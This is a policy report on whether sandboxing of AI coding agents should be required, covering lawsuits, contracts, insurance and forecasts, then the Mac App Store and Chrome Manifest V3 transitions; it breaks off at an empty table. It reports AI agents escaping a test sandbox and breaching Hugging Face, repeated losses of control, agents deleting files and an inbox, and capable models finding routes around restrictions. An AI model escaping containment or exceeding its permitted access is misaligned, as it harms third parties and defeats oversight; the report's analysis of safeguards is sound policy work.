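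The US agencies' voluntary practices for such testing already include much of this. The Vanguard USA reports that they recommend outside auditors and planted decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a run should begin only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. A regulator could make these steps compulsory for the most capable models. Some tests need features that strict isolation removes, so the rule would also need a process for approving exceptions, preferably run by someone who does not need the test results.

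The arguments about a mandate would support different graded rules in these settings:

| Argument | Hobbyist's laptop | Hospital workstation | Laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect people who did not choose the risk | No mandate, unless the agent can affect others | Compulsory sandbox and limits on records | Strictest rule, set by law |
| Make up for users who can't judge commands | On by default, and harder for a novice to turn off | A boundary that staff can't relax | Lightest rule, since the users are experts |
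| Correct vendors' incentives | Vendors must ship the sandbox switched on | Vendors must also let administrators lock it | Outside checks on the developer's own tests |
| Respect the owner's control | The owner may turn it off | The hospital decides, not its staff | The laboratory decides, until outsiders are at risk |

The arguments conflict least over the hospital. They conflict more over the laboratory, where a rule based only on users' expertise would be the most lenient, even though experts ran the tests that went wrong in 2026. They also conflict over a novice at home, who may be no better than the hospital's administrator at judging a command but owns the computer and most of what could be lost. A reasonable compromise for the novice would be an override that covers one folder and expires at the end of the session. The novice could still do anything, but would have to choose each time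 to work without protection.

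## What would make sandboxing a general requirement?

A law that makes everyone sandbox their AI agents is unlikely before the end of 2028. Companies are more likely to require sandboxing at work, because a lawsuit, an insurer, a large customer or an expensive accident makes an unsandboxed agent hard to justify. OpenAI has already tightened its rules after such an accident. These pressures hardly affect someone who installs an open-source agent at home.

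### Two states pursue OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". The agents were in a sandbox, so the dispute is about whether the sandbox was good enough and whether anyone was watching it.

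IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out Bonta's two legal claims. He alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. He also argues that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning something that affects a community or a considerable number of people, and that its potential harm outweighed its social value. Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure that reflects the company's own reports rather than confirmed cyberattacks.

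Bonta wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Hugging Face logged roughly 17,600 actions. Even if a court counted each one as a violation, which is far from certain, each defendant would owe about $44 million. A court order could matter more than the penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If Bonta won such an order, isolation would become mandatory for OpenAI without a new law.

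No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the state appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint may be fair, but it could weaken OpenAI's defence, because the company would find it hard to argue that a risk known to every lab was unforeseeable.

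Alabama's case is at an earlier stage. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026), Steve Marshall announced a subpoena on 24 August. He is investigating whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws when it ran a model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that he wants the company's safety protocols, its records of model behaviour and an account of the damage. The documents could show which controls OpenAI considered and rejected.

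Marshall and 14 other Republican attorneys general had already written to OpenAI to demand that it stop the tests that led to the attack until it showed that it could run them safely. Bonta is a Democrat, so the pressure from states comes from both parties.

### How a precaution becomes an expected one

A court can hold a company liable for failing to sandbox an agent even if no statute mentions sandboxing. In a negligence case, the injured party has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. To decide this, courts look at what similar companies do, what experts advise, and how the cost of a precaution compares with the harm it could prevent.

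Common practice is useful evidence, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tug owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

Suppose a company's unsandboxed coding agent follows a planted instruction to upload a client's data. The client's lawyers could point out that two leading agents sandbox commands by default, that six government cyber agencies advise isolation, and that the company could have locked the sandbox on for all its staff. The company might reply that an automatic reviewer was checking the agent's actions. If a court rejected that reply, other companies' lawyers would probably advise them to turn the sandbox on, and the next claimant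 could then show that even more companies use sandboxes.

The law firm Stewarts describes a similar test in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) for claims against a company that runs an agent. Proving that the agent has "gone rogue" is unlikely to be enough. The claimant would also have to show that the company failed to take sensible measures to prevent, limit or deal with the breach.

The California suit may never produce a ruling of this kind, because Bonta's claims are not negligence claims and the parties could settle. A judgment about hacking tests run with reduced safeguards would also give little guidance to a developer whose agent fixes a failing software test.

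Some of the facts favour OpenAI rather than the state. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents escaped by chaining together previously unknown flaws. But it also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs this way in July, but not these tests. A court might find the lack of monitoring harder to excuse than an unknown flaw in a package server.

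### Contract terms

A customer can require isolation by contract, without waiting for a court ruling. Voluntary guidance often enters contracts through security questionnaires. A hospital might ask whether a vendor's agent has a strict network allowlist, as the US agencies' Key Practices recommend, and make the answer a term of the contract. The guidance would still be voluntary, but the vendor would breach the contract by running its agents without the allowlist. An auditor could check compliance every year.

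There are signs of demand for such terms, though mostly for ones covering what happens after an incident. ExecutiveGov reports that more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence. A customer with audit rights could at least find out that a sandbox was off.

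Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) advises companies to compare their indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) with who controls the credentials, configuration, monitoring and incident response. Contracts that match indemnities to control would tend to place the loss on whoever could have turned on the sandbox, usually the vendor for a hosted agent and the employer for a local one. An employer who bears the loss would have a reason to lock the sandbox setting.

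### Insurance

Insurers can make a precaution nearly mandatory by refusing to cover companies that lack it. Many cyber insurers did this with multi-factor authentication, a second check at login, after heavy ransomware losses around 2020. They don't yet seem to be doing it with sandboxes. The insurers, brokers and law firms cited below discuss agents at length, but none quotes a 2026 policy clause or underwriting rule that requires a sandbox.

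Fenwick, a law firm, reports that the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for the American industry, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. It removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. The exclusion leaves a company to bear more of its own losses, which gives it some reason to prevent them. But as Fenwick describes it, the exclusion depends on the cause of the harm and not on the company's precautions, so a sandbox would not restore the cover.

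In the separate market for cyber policies, insurers have mostly tried to reassure customers. Reuters reports in *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* that they are generally clarifying how existing wording applies to AI rather than adding exclusions. Beazley, for example, launched a "clarifying endorsement" for its cyber product in September, according to Insurance Age's *Beazley addresses rise in AI-related cyber threats with new endorsement* (2026). Some insurers are discussing narrower exclusions, one for losses that a single model causes at many companies at once and another for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision.

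Insurance can also pay much less for an AI claim than the policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a company with $5 million of cyber insurance that might receive only $500,000.

The closest thing to an underwriting rule is the advice in Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* that insurers ask, at policy renewal, which access controls keep a company's agents within their defined scope. The piece predicts that companies with poor answers may face exclusions, restricted cover or much higher premiums. A sandbox would be a good answer, but a company could also describe its limits on credentials.

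Insurers can't easily price a discount for sandboxing because they have few past claims from which to calculate how much it reduces losses. Many of the losses that worry them also involve an agent with valid credentials, such as a company's own agent deleting the company's records. A sandbox would not necessarily prevent that deletion. The company may also have no claim, because cyber policies typically cover break-ins, as Infosecurity Magazine points out. Insurers may therefore ask about credentials and logs before sandboxes. Morgan Lewis already advises policyholders to keep records of an agent's instructions, permissions, decisions and human approvals.

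### What the July incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI learned that weak containment is expensive from the disruption to its own research, without a court or an insurer having to show it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Immediately after the attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume.

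OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The new monitoring continuously uses additional computing power, roughly 20% of the amount needed to run the monitored models.

The attack was only one reason for the delays. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities, which would have called for stricter controls anyway. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It also reports outside experts' estimate that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) cautions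 that OpenAI may have taken that computing power from its existing research budget. The lost research time was probably worth more, but OpenAI has not given a figure.

OpenAI now requires stricter isolation for its own research, but this mandate applies only to OpenAI. Other laboratories have a strong reason to do the same before they suffer a similar loss. Writing in SC Media, security executive Ziv Karliner draws the same lesson for businesses in general and argues that they should budget for security as part of the cost of deployment.

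Companies have much less incentive to sandbox agents that run on users' laptops. When Codex deletes someone's home folder, the user loses the files and OpenAI's research continues. OpenAI may lose customers if this happens often, but it has to weigh the damage to its reputation against users' annoyance at blocked commands.

### Isolation is getting cheaper

Operating-system makers and cloud companies are building more of the sandbox themselves. Docker launched isolated cloud sandboxes on 26 August, with ready-made types for Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, Copilot and Gemini CLI (*Release notes*, 2026). Red Hat has tested sandboxed execution with several agent frameworks for its own AI platform. Microsoft supplies the MXC sandbox on Windows, and the newsletter Outcome Engineering reports that OpenAI and Nvidia support it. GitLab includes sandbox software in its default container image, so customers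 who keep that image and its settings don't have to install anything.

Lower prices make the other pressures stronger. A company that could have set up a sandbox in ten minutes will struggle to convince a court that the precaution was too burdensome, and a customer can demand one without reducing its choice of vendors. But supply doesn't create much demand by itself. In Prasakis's survey, most people who had never used a sandbox had not considered using one, although free ones existed. Cloud sandbox providers also charge for computing time.

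### Why the pressure may not be enough

People increasingly want agents to work for hours without stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organisation now logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, whereas in June the agents' total was below the humans'. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents was using more than $600 of model use a day at public prices. When one person runs several agents at once, a sandbox that blocks a download can halt all of them, perhaps overnight.

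This demand can also favor sandboxes, because nobody can read approval prompts from that many agents, and a sandbox lets most commands run without approval. People who want uninterrupted work are likely to accept a sandbox with generous limits and resist one that is strict or fails closed. This could limit what a mandate achieves, since a company under pressure to keep its agents running may choose the loosest settings the rule allows.

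Competition can also discourage vendors from being the first to add a strict sandbox, even if they would all accept a rule that applied equally to everyone. If one vendor adds a strict sandbox and its rival adds an automatic reviewer that rarely interrupts, some customers will prefer the rival.

Confidence in the models may become the strongest argument against a mandate. Anthropic's newer models take harmful actions less often in its simulated tests, and a company might reasonably question the need to sandbox an agent that almost never misbehaves. But Anthropic warns that while more capable models make fewer mistakes, they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, including ways around restrictions. People could therefore remove sandboxes because everyday accidents have become less common, even as the rarer failures become more serious.

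Finally, some agents reach users without passing through a store, a vendor's contract or an employer's administrator. When someone downloads OpenClaw and runs it with a free model, there may be no defendant who can pay, no insurance policyholder and no supplier for a customer to hold to a sandboxing requirement. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, describes how OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and notes that it was hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Even an expert can run such an agent on personal accounts, where no employer's sandbox policy applies.

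### Congress after the 2026 elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged strong AI legislation much more likely than before. But any federal law passed before the end of 2028 will need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

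The main bills and the industry's proposal all deal with frontier developers. In October, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (Tom's Hardware) described a draft that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. The government could block a model's release only if it risked causing $1 billion in damage, or killing or injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would have to report such a danger within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department would then have to convince a federal judge to block the release. The draft covers the loss of control over agents, but a stolen SSH key or a deleted photo collection would fall far below its threshold.

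A more modest bill from Senator Edward Markey could have a larger indirect effect. ExecutiveGov reports that it would create a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity and AI incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, but it could establish which controls had failed and which would have worked. Courts and insurers currently have to rely heavily on companies' own accounts for this information.

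States can continue to legislate in the meantime. None of the three main frontier bills would override stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues. A state legislature could therefore require isolation for frontier testing even if Congress did nothing. Large laboratories would find it hard to avoid such a rule in California, where several are based.

### The five degrees by the end of 2028

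The percentages in this table are rough inferences from the evidence above and not published forecasts.

| Degree | What has happened | Likely by the end of 2028 | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Codex, Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor all offer a sandbox | All four run one directly on Windows as well as on Mac and Linux (80%) | Lower if Apple removes the deprecated tool that Mac sandboxes depend on |
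| On by default | Codex and Cursor turn theirs on; Claude Code and Copilot don't | Claude Code or Copilot does so too (75%) | Lower if EU regulators accept an automatic reviewer as a secure default |
| Enforceable by an administrator | Codex and Copilot allow it; Claude Code does with a gap | Most large banks and hospital groups that use coding agents require a sandbox (65%) | Higher if a major cyber insurer makes it a condition of cover |
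| A condition of distribution | Apple requires a sandbox in the Mac App Store, but developers can distribute agents elsewhere | A major platform owner adopts an isolation rule written for agents (30%), or one that also covers software from outside its store (5%) | Higher if malicious code spreads from one user's agent to another's on a large scale |
| Required by law | No US federal law or EU rule requires an execution sandbox by name | A US state or Congress requires isolation for frontier testing (30%), or for ordinary users' agents (2%) | Higher if an escaped agent kills people or shuts down essential services |

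The estimate for defaults is high partly because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires products to ship with secure defaults from 11 December 2027. Vendors also have a commercial reason to switch, since a well-designed sandbox reduces permission prompts. The estimate isn't higher because Anthropic has chosen a reviewer instead.

Administrators' rules are harder to forecast because nobody has published a count of the companies that already require a sandbox. Banks and hospitals are used to audits, hold other people's data and can apply a sandbox setting to thousands of computers, but they may prefer to ban local agents or move them to the vendor's cloud. Companies that ban local agents would not need a sandbox rule, and those that move them to the cloud would need it less.

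A court order against OpenAI could come before any statute. It would bind only OpenAI, so it would not count as a general law in the table, but it might describe adequate isolation in more detail than any legislature has. Other laboratories could then treat that description as the minimum, and a state could copy it into a bill. A dismissal would change practice less, since OpenAI has already tightened its sandboxes, but it would remove one reason for competitors to do the same.

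## What happened when Apple and Google forced developers onto restricted platforms?

Apple and Google each moved nearly all the software in their own stores onto a more restrictive platform. Both transitions took longer than planned, and there is little evidence of how much safer they made users. Since June 2012, Apple has required new apps in the Mac App Store to run in a sandbox. Between 2022 and 2026, Google replaced an older, more powerful kind of Chrome extension with one built to a newer specification, Manifest V3. Developers who disliked Apple's rule could still offer their apps on their own websites, but those who disliked Google's could avoid it only if their users switched browsers.

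### How a Mac app gets its permissions

Apple introduced a sandbox for the Mac in 2007 and at first used it almost entirely for its own system processes. In 2011 it released the App Sandbox, a simpler way for other developers to use the same mechanism. Developers configure it through entitlements, which are named permissions built into the app (Blochberger, Rieck and colleagues, *State of the Sandbox*, 2019).

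One entitlement turns the sandbox on. An app with only that entitlement can't reach the user's files, camera or microphone. The developer adds others from a list of roughly 50 to regain abilities such as recording sound or connecting to the internet. The app's digital signature covers the entitlements, which protects them from tampering. Apple's reviewers check an app's entitlements before accepting it, and may ask the developer to justify one in writing.

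Each sandboxed app also gets a container, a private folder that it treats as the user's home folder. If the app needs a document from somewhere else, macOS shows an Open window that runs outside the app, and the app gains access to whatever file the user picks there, without a separate approval prompt. This works well for a word processor but badly for a program that has to find files by itself.

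Some apps need an ability that no ordinary entitlement provides, such as controlling another app. Their developers can request a temporary exception, which Apple may later withdraw.

Apple designed its sandbox to limit the damage from an app that has a bug or that an attacker has taken over. According to its documentation, the sandbox was not meant to protect against deliberately malicious apps. As Blochberger and colleagues point out, a malicious messaging app with permission to read the user's contacts could upload them all without leaving the sandbox.

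### Two postponements and a concession

Apple originally set November 2011 as the deadline for developers to adopt the sandbox. MacRumors' *Mac App Store Sandboxing Requirement Pushed to March as Uncertainty Looms* (2011) reported the first delay, to 1 March 2012, and listed the kinds of app likely to lose functions, including file-transfer programs, backup tools, programs that control a music player, and utilities that expand typed abbreviations in any app.

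In February 2012 Apple postponed the deadline again, to 1 June. MacStories' *Apple Confirms Sandboxing Deadline For Mac App Store Apps on June 1* (2012) quotes the email confirming the date. Apple said that developers could still submit bug fixes for unsandboxed apps already in the store, and invited anyone with technical obstacles to get in touch. Some developers wanted a third delay so that they could discuss the problems at Apple's annual conference, which began ten days after the deadline, but Apple didn't grant one.

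The concession for bug fixes spared customers from losing apps they had already bought, but it may also have given older apps a lasting advantage. In *Mac App Store submission rejected for missing sandbox*, a 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complains that the store's automatic checker rejected a new window manager, a program that moves and resizes other apps' windows. A similar app without the sandbox was still in the store and receiving updates. Quinn, the Apple support engineer, replied that sandboxed apps can't use the accessibility functions the new program needed, but could not speak for the store's policy. It seems likely that the older app is there because of the 2012 concession. If so, the sandbox rule now protects it from new competitors.

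### Why Sourcetree left

The most detailed complaint came from Atlassian (2012), which makes Sourcetree, a free graphical program for developers who use Git and similar tools. Atlassian announced in February that it would stop sending Sourcetree updates to the store, for three main reasons.

Sourcetree needed to open folders without the user selecting them each time. Users could type or paste a project's location, and the program would suggest where to save a new one. In the sandbox, they would have to browse to every folder. Sourcetree would also lose access to most of a user's projects each time it restarted, making its main project list useless. Apple published instructions for restoring such access just after Atlassian posted its complaint, less than two weeks before the deadline at the time.

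The program also relied on the user's existing SSH keys and Git settings. The container hid the real home folder, so connections to remote servers would fail until the user set them up again. Apple offered a way to move old files into the container, but not to copy them. When Sourcetree's developer tried it, the program worked, but the keys disappeared from the home folder, where other tools expected them.

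Finally, Sourcetree opened other programs. For example, it could start a terminal in the project's folder, which would now require a temporary exception. Atlassian didn't want to depend on exceptions because reviewers would reconsider them at every update and Apple had said it would eventually remove them.

Atlassian called sandboxing a good idea in principle but objected to Apple's version. That distinction is only partly convincing, because a sandbox that hides SSH keys from an app is working as intended, even though Sourcetree had a legitimate use for them. Other complaints were about gaps in Apple's implementation, and Apple fixed at least one before the deadline by letting Sourcetree cancel jobs it had started.

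### Departures and returns

The developer Marco Arment argued in *The Mac App Store’s future of irrelevance* (2012) that Apple had misjudged its position. Apple was used to telling developers to comply or leave, but on the Mac many were better off leaving, and some had to. They had put up with a store that offered no way to charge for upgrades, but they would not accept having to remove features as well.

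Arment worried more that customers would lose confidence in the Mac App Store. Someone who bought an app there might find a few months later that its developer had left, and would buy the next app directly. He expected serious buyers to stop visiting the store. As buyers lost confidence, he thought, fewer developers could afford to sell only through the store, and Apple could never make it the only source of Mac software.

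He was right that the store would not become the only source of apps, but it did not empty. Blochberger and colleagues found 8,366 free apps there in 2017 and 2018, about a quarter of its catalogue. They did not count sales, and the total does not show whether the store had the apps that professionals wanted.

Some well-known apps left the Mac App Store, and a few came back. According to the dated headlines in *Posts Tagged “Sandboxing”*, an index on the developer Michael Tsai's blog, the abbreviation tool TextExpander left in June 2012 and the web editor Coda in May 2014. BBEdit, a text editor popular with programmers, left in October 2014. Headlines mentioned its return by February 2019, and it reappeared in the store that April with a subscription. The design program Sketch was gone from December 2015 to January 2024.

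Sandboxing was only one reason for these moves. BBEdit's subscription suggests that how developers could charge in the store also mattered, as Arment had said of others. Readers also can't tell from a headline whether an app came back because Apple loosened the sandbox or because its developer accepted the limits.

Developers who stayed in the Mac App Store also faced extra work. In *Mac App Store and Investing Engineering Time* (2022), the developer of Kaleidoscope, a program for comparing files, says the team spent almost a month making a command-line tool work within the sandbox, then waited another month for a review that had still not finished. The developer argues that the work added no security, because a sandboxed app that ran the tool would already have passed on its own restrictions. This is one company's account, written in frustration, but it shows that the rule was still creating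 work for developers a decade after it took effect.

### What researchers found on people's Macs

Blochberger and colleagues measured how widely Mac apps used the sandbox. From November 2017 to September 2018, they downloaded every free app they could find in the German Mac App Store. They also collected 4,672 working apps from MacUpdate, a download site that doesn't require a sandbox. They read each app's entitlements, launched it, waited about 30 seconds, and checked in macOS whether the sandbox was actually on.

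Pastukhova, Synytsia and Stulova repeated the study in *State of the Application Sandboxing on macOS* (2024), adding programs from GitHub and Homebrew Cask, a catalogue of Mac software. All three worked at MacPaw, which makes Mac software.

| Where the apps came from | Sandboxed in the 2019 study | Sandboxed in the 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Mac App Store | 7,825 of 8,366 (93.5%) | 4,275 of 4,314 (99.1%) |
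| MacUpdate | 511 of 4,672 (10.9%) | 147 of 564 (26.1%) |
| GitHub and Homebrew Cask | – | 313 of 1,757 (17.8%) |

The 2019 paper's abstract gives the store's figure as more than 94%, slightly higher than the figure calculated from the paper's own counts. Over 89% of the MacUpdate apps ran without a sandbox.

Nearly all the unsandboxed apps in the store dated from before the rule. The other six had the right entitlement but still ran unconfined. Blochberger and colleagues traced this to a bug in macOS, which failed to read entitlements that began with a certain invisible marker and so skipped the sandbox. A malicious developer could have used this to get an unconfined app into the store. Apple fixed the bug after the researchers reported it.

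The gap between the store and MacUpdate doesn't by itself prove that Apple's rule made the difference, since developers whose apps could not work in a sandbox had a good reason to go elsewhere. The 173 apps that appeared in both places are a fairer test. Of these, 94 (more than half) used the sandbox only in their store version, 53 used it in both versions and 26 in neither. Some of the MacUpdate versions may have been out of date or had extra features, but the comparison still supports the researchers' conclusion that enforcement was the main reason Mac apps used the sandbox.

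Developers who had to use the sandbox were selective about the permissions (entitlements) they requested. About 65% of the sandboxed store apps could make network connections and 43% could change files that the user selected, while the most common temporary exception appeared in only about 3%. Researchers inspected the apps with the most entitlements by hand and found nothing suspicious. But as developers updated their apps, they added more than twice as many entitlements as they removed.

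The 2024 study suggests that sandboxing has become more common even where nobody requires it. Pastukhova and colleagues think Apple's rule may have influenced other sources of software. The evidence is thin, because their MacUpdate sample was much smaller and may have contained quite different apps. More than 28% of the programs they tried failed to launch. Their "open-source" figure is also imprecise, since most programs in that group came from Homebrew Cask, which carries commercial programs too.

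The two studies show that Apple's rule put thousands of apps in sandboxes, but neither measured harm, so they don't show how many attacks or accidents sandboxing prevented.

### What Manifest V3 changed

A browser extension is a program that adds functions to a browser, such as ad blocking or filling in passwords. Its manifest file lists the permissions it needs and specifies how it runs. In late 2018, Google set out its plan for a third version of the manifest specification, arguing that too many extensions had turned malicious and that the old design gave all extensions too much power.

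Under Manifest V2, whenever a page requested an image or a script, Chrome paused the request and passed it to extensions such as ad blockers, whose code could allow, block or change it. The same access that let an extension stop trackers also let a malicious one redirect shoppers or alter pages.

Under Manifest V3, the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them without running the extension's code on each request. For example, an ad blocker might include a rule that blocks every request to a certain advertising company. But the extension can only use conditions that Google's rule format supports, and Google limits the number of rules. An extension with the right permissions can still watch traffic, but it can no longer hold a request while its code determines how to handle it.

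Two other changes affected many extensions that had nothing to do with advertising. All of an extension's code must now be in the package that its developer submits to Google, so the extension can't download new code later or turn text into code as it runs. Chrome also shuts down an extension's background process when it is idle, whereas previously the process could run all the time. Google's *Known issues* page explains that this saves memory and says Google won't offer a permanent version. Ad-blocker makers feared that advertisements would appear briefly while their extensions restarted.

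### The long phase-out

Google stopped accepting new public extensions built on Manifest V2 in January 2022 and planned to end support for existing ones in January 2023. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* (Pantelaios and Kapravelos, 2024) draws on a collection of extensions built up over six years by downloading each day's updates. Less than 5% of all extensions had moved to Manifest V3 by the time Google paused the plan in December 2022, although the new version already accounted for about 40% of daily updates. Many of the others presumably had developers who rarely updated them.

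Google used the pause to fill some of the gaps. David Li's *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3* reports that by November 2023 Google had let background processes stay awake longer in some situations, given extensions that run users' own scripts a dedicated interface, and raised the limits on ad blockers' rules. An extension can now include up to 330,000 fixed rules and add 30,000 more as it runs, according to Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* (2024).

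By early 2024, nine in ten new uploads used Manifest V3. That May, Google reported that over 85% of actively maintained extensions had moved to it. But Pantelaios and Kapravelos found about 3,100 extensions that had switched to the new version and then gone back.

The final stages come from Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*:

- In June 2024, test versions of Chrome began to warn people who still had old extensions.
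- In October 2024, Google began to disable those extensions in the ordinary version, but users could turn them back on.
- In July 2025, it removed that option. Companies with a special policy could keep old extensions working until they upgraded to Chrome 139.
- On 31 August 2026, Google's deadline for the Chrome Web Store arrived, and the last Manifest V2 extensions lost their place there.

Some users had kept old extensions working through hidden settings. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that Chrome 150 and 151 would remove those settings too. A Google engineer said the company could not support the old code forever and considered it too complex to maintain.

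### Did malicious extensions stop working?

Pantelaios and Kapravelos tested Google's security argument. They collected 517 Manifest V2 extensions that security companies and earlier researchers had identified as malicious, and wrote a program to convert them to V3. They then ran each converted extension in a browser and counted it as still harmful if it loaded correctly and tried to contact a known malicious address.

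After the automatic conversion, 154 of the 517 extensions (29.8%) were still harmful. The researchers then made a change that brought in outside code through files that an extension makes available to web pages, a feature Manifest V3 permits. This raised the number to 290 (56.1%). No category of malicious extension disappeared.

Manifest V3 does not necessarily stop the other 44%. The researchers acknowledge that their converter could not handle every extension, so some may have failed because of a poor conversion rather than a security rule. A criminal who rewrote the code by hand could probably get more of them to work. But the experiment did not include Google's review, which might have caught some of the 290 before anyone installed them.

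The paper's most favourable figure is its claim that Manifest V3 removed 87.8% of the interfaces linked to malicious behaviour. But in the paper's own table, 87.8% is the share of the malicious extensions that used one function, `eval`, which runs text as code. Banning `eval` closes a very common route of attack, but the danger hasn't necessarily fallen by 87.8%.

Attackers have since adapted to Manifest V3. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025), a study of harmful extensions that pose as AI tools, found some that steal data and redirect users while working within its limits. The declared rules meant to replace risky live code can also send a browser to the wrong page.

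### Did ad blockers get worse?

Many critics expected ad blockers to suffer most. *Chrome Users Beware* (2021), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, collected objections from makers of privacy extensions. One of them, Ghostery, called the change a "detrimental step back for internet privacy". But by late 2023, the chief technology officer of AdGuard, which makes an ad blocker, was praising browser makers for listening to developers, in a statement published by Google.

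*Privacy vs. Profit* (2025), a study from Goethe University Frankfurt, compared the old and new versions of four popular ad blockers: Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands and uBlock Origin, whose new version is called uBlock Origin Lite. In November 2024, the researchers ran ten copies of Chrome side by side on 114 websites with ads. One copy had no blocker, as a baseline, and the others had different blockers or a combination of them. Each copy accepted the site's cookies, reloaded the page and scrolled through it while other software counted the ads and trackers. The researchers repeated the process ten times.

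On average, the new versions of the ad blockers blocked 0.04 fewer advertisements and 1.62 more trackers per site than the old ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The new version of one blocker, Stands, stopped about six more trackers per site than its older version. Some makers had worried that extensions running together would compete for a shared allowance of rules, but running several new blockers at once did not make them less effective. Two further samples of 191 and 185 websites gave similar results.

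Users might still notice a difference. In 14 of 100 pairs of screenshots, the new version left a visible empty space where the old one didn't. The reverse happened in two pairs.

These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but they don't cover the situations in which live blocking should help most. The tests covered home pages, display advertisements and default settings, but not video, and they excluded websites that try to detect and defeat ad blockers. Someone who writes complicated custom rules in uBlock Origin could lose a great deal without affecting these averages. Neowin's *Google Chrome is killing all uBlock Origin bypasses* (2026) reports that its writers found the Lite version not quite as good as the original, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

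The study also tested the earliest Manifest V3 versions of AdGuard and uBlock, and they did as well as later ones. But the researchers apparently ran the early versions long after Google had raised the limits, so the test can't show how they would have performed under the original plan or whether Google's concessions were necessary.

Other kinds of extension lost more. *Developers Insight On Manifest v3 Privacy and Security Webextensions* (2025) found concerns in a majority of the projects it covered. Some developers moved their extensions to Manifest V3 without losing anything, while others removed functions or refused to update. Developers' complaints included the lack of a safe place to store confidential data. A qualitative study like this is good for finding problems but can't show what share of all extensions has them.

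In a comment on a Mozilla blog post, a developer in Brazil described writing an extension to help an accounting firm log in to government services with its clients' certificates. The extension had to intercept each login request, which Chrome's Manifest V3 didn't allow. The developer went back to Manifest V2 and planned to make everyone in the office use Firefox.

### What Firefox and Brave did

Firefox supports Manifest V3 but kept the feature that Google removed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said in *Manifest V3 & Manifest V2 (March 2024 update)* (2024) that extensions could still block requests in real time under either version. It had no plans to drop Manifest V2 and expected to give at least 12 months' notice if that changed. Mozilla could take this position because Firefox has its own browser engine and extension store.

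Brave had less freedom because, like Microsoft Edge and Opera, it is built on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. When Google deletes code from Chromium, these browsers lose it too unless they put it back. In *Some extensions suddenly turned off because they are "no longer supported"*, a 2026 thread on Brave's forum, the company explains that it doesn't have enough developers to restore full support with every update.

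Brave chose a narrower solution, hosting four Manifest V2 extensions (AdGuard, NoScript, uBlock Origin and uMatrix) on its own servers. It says it will support them for as long as it can. It turns off other Manifest V2 extensions once Google removes them from the store, because nobody would be supplying security updates. Brave's own ad blocker is part of the browser and doesn't depend on either manifest version.

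Edge, the other large Chromium browser, followed Google. On 7 August, Microsoft (2026) announced the next stage of Edge's move to Manifest V3, and Windows Central's *Mozilla Firefox and Brave keep uBlock Origin alive* reported that uBlock Origin would soon stop working in Edge. uBlock Origin's developer expected Opera to follow Chrome too, but in June Opera told Neowin that it still intended to support the old extensions.

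### The two migrations compared

| | Mac App Store | Manifest V3 | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
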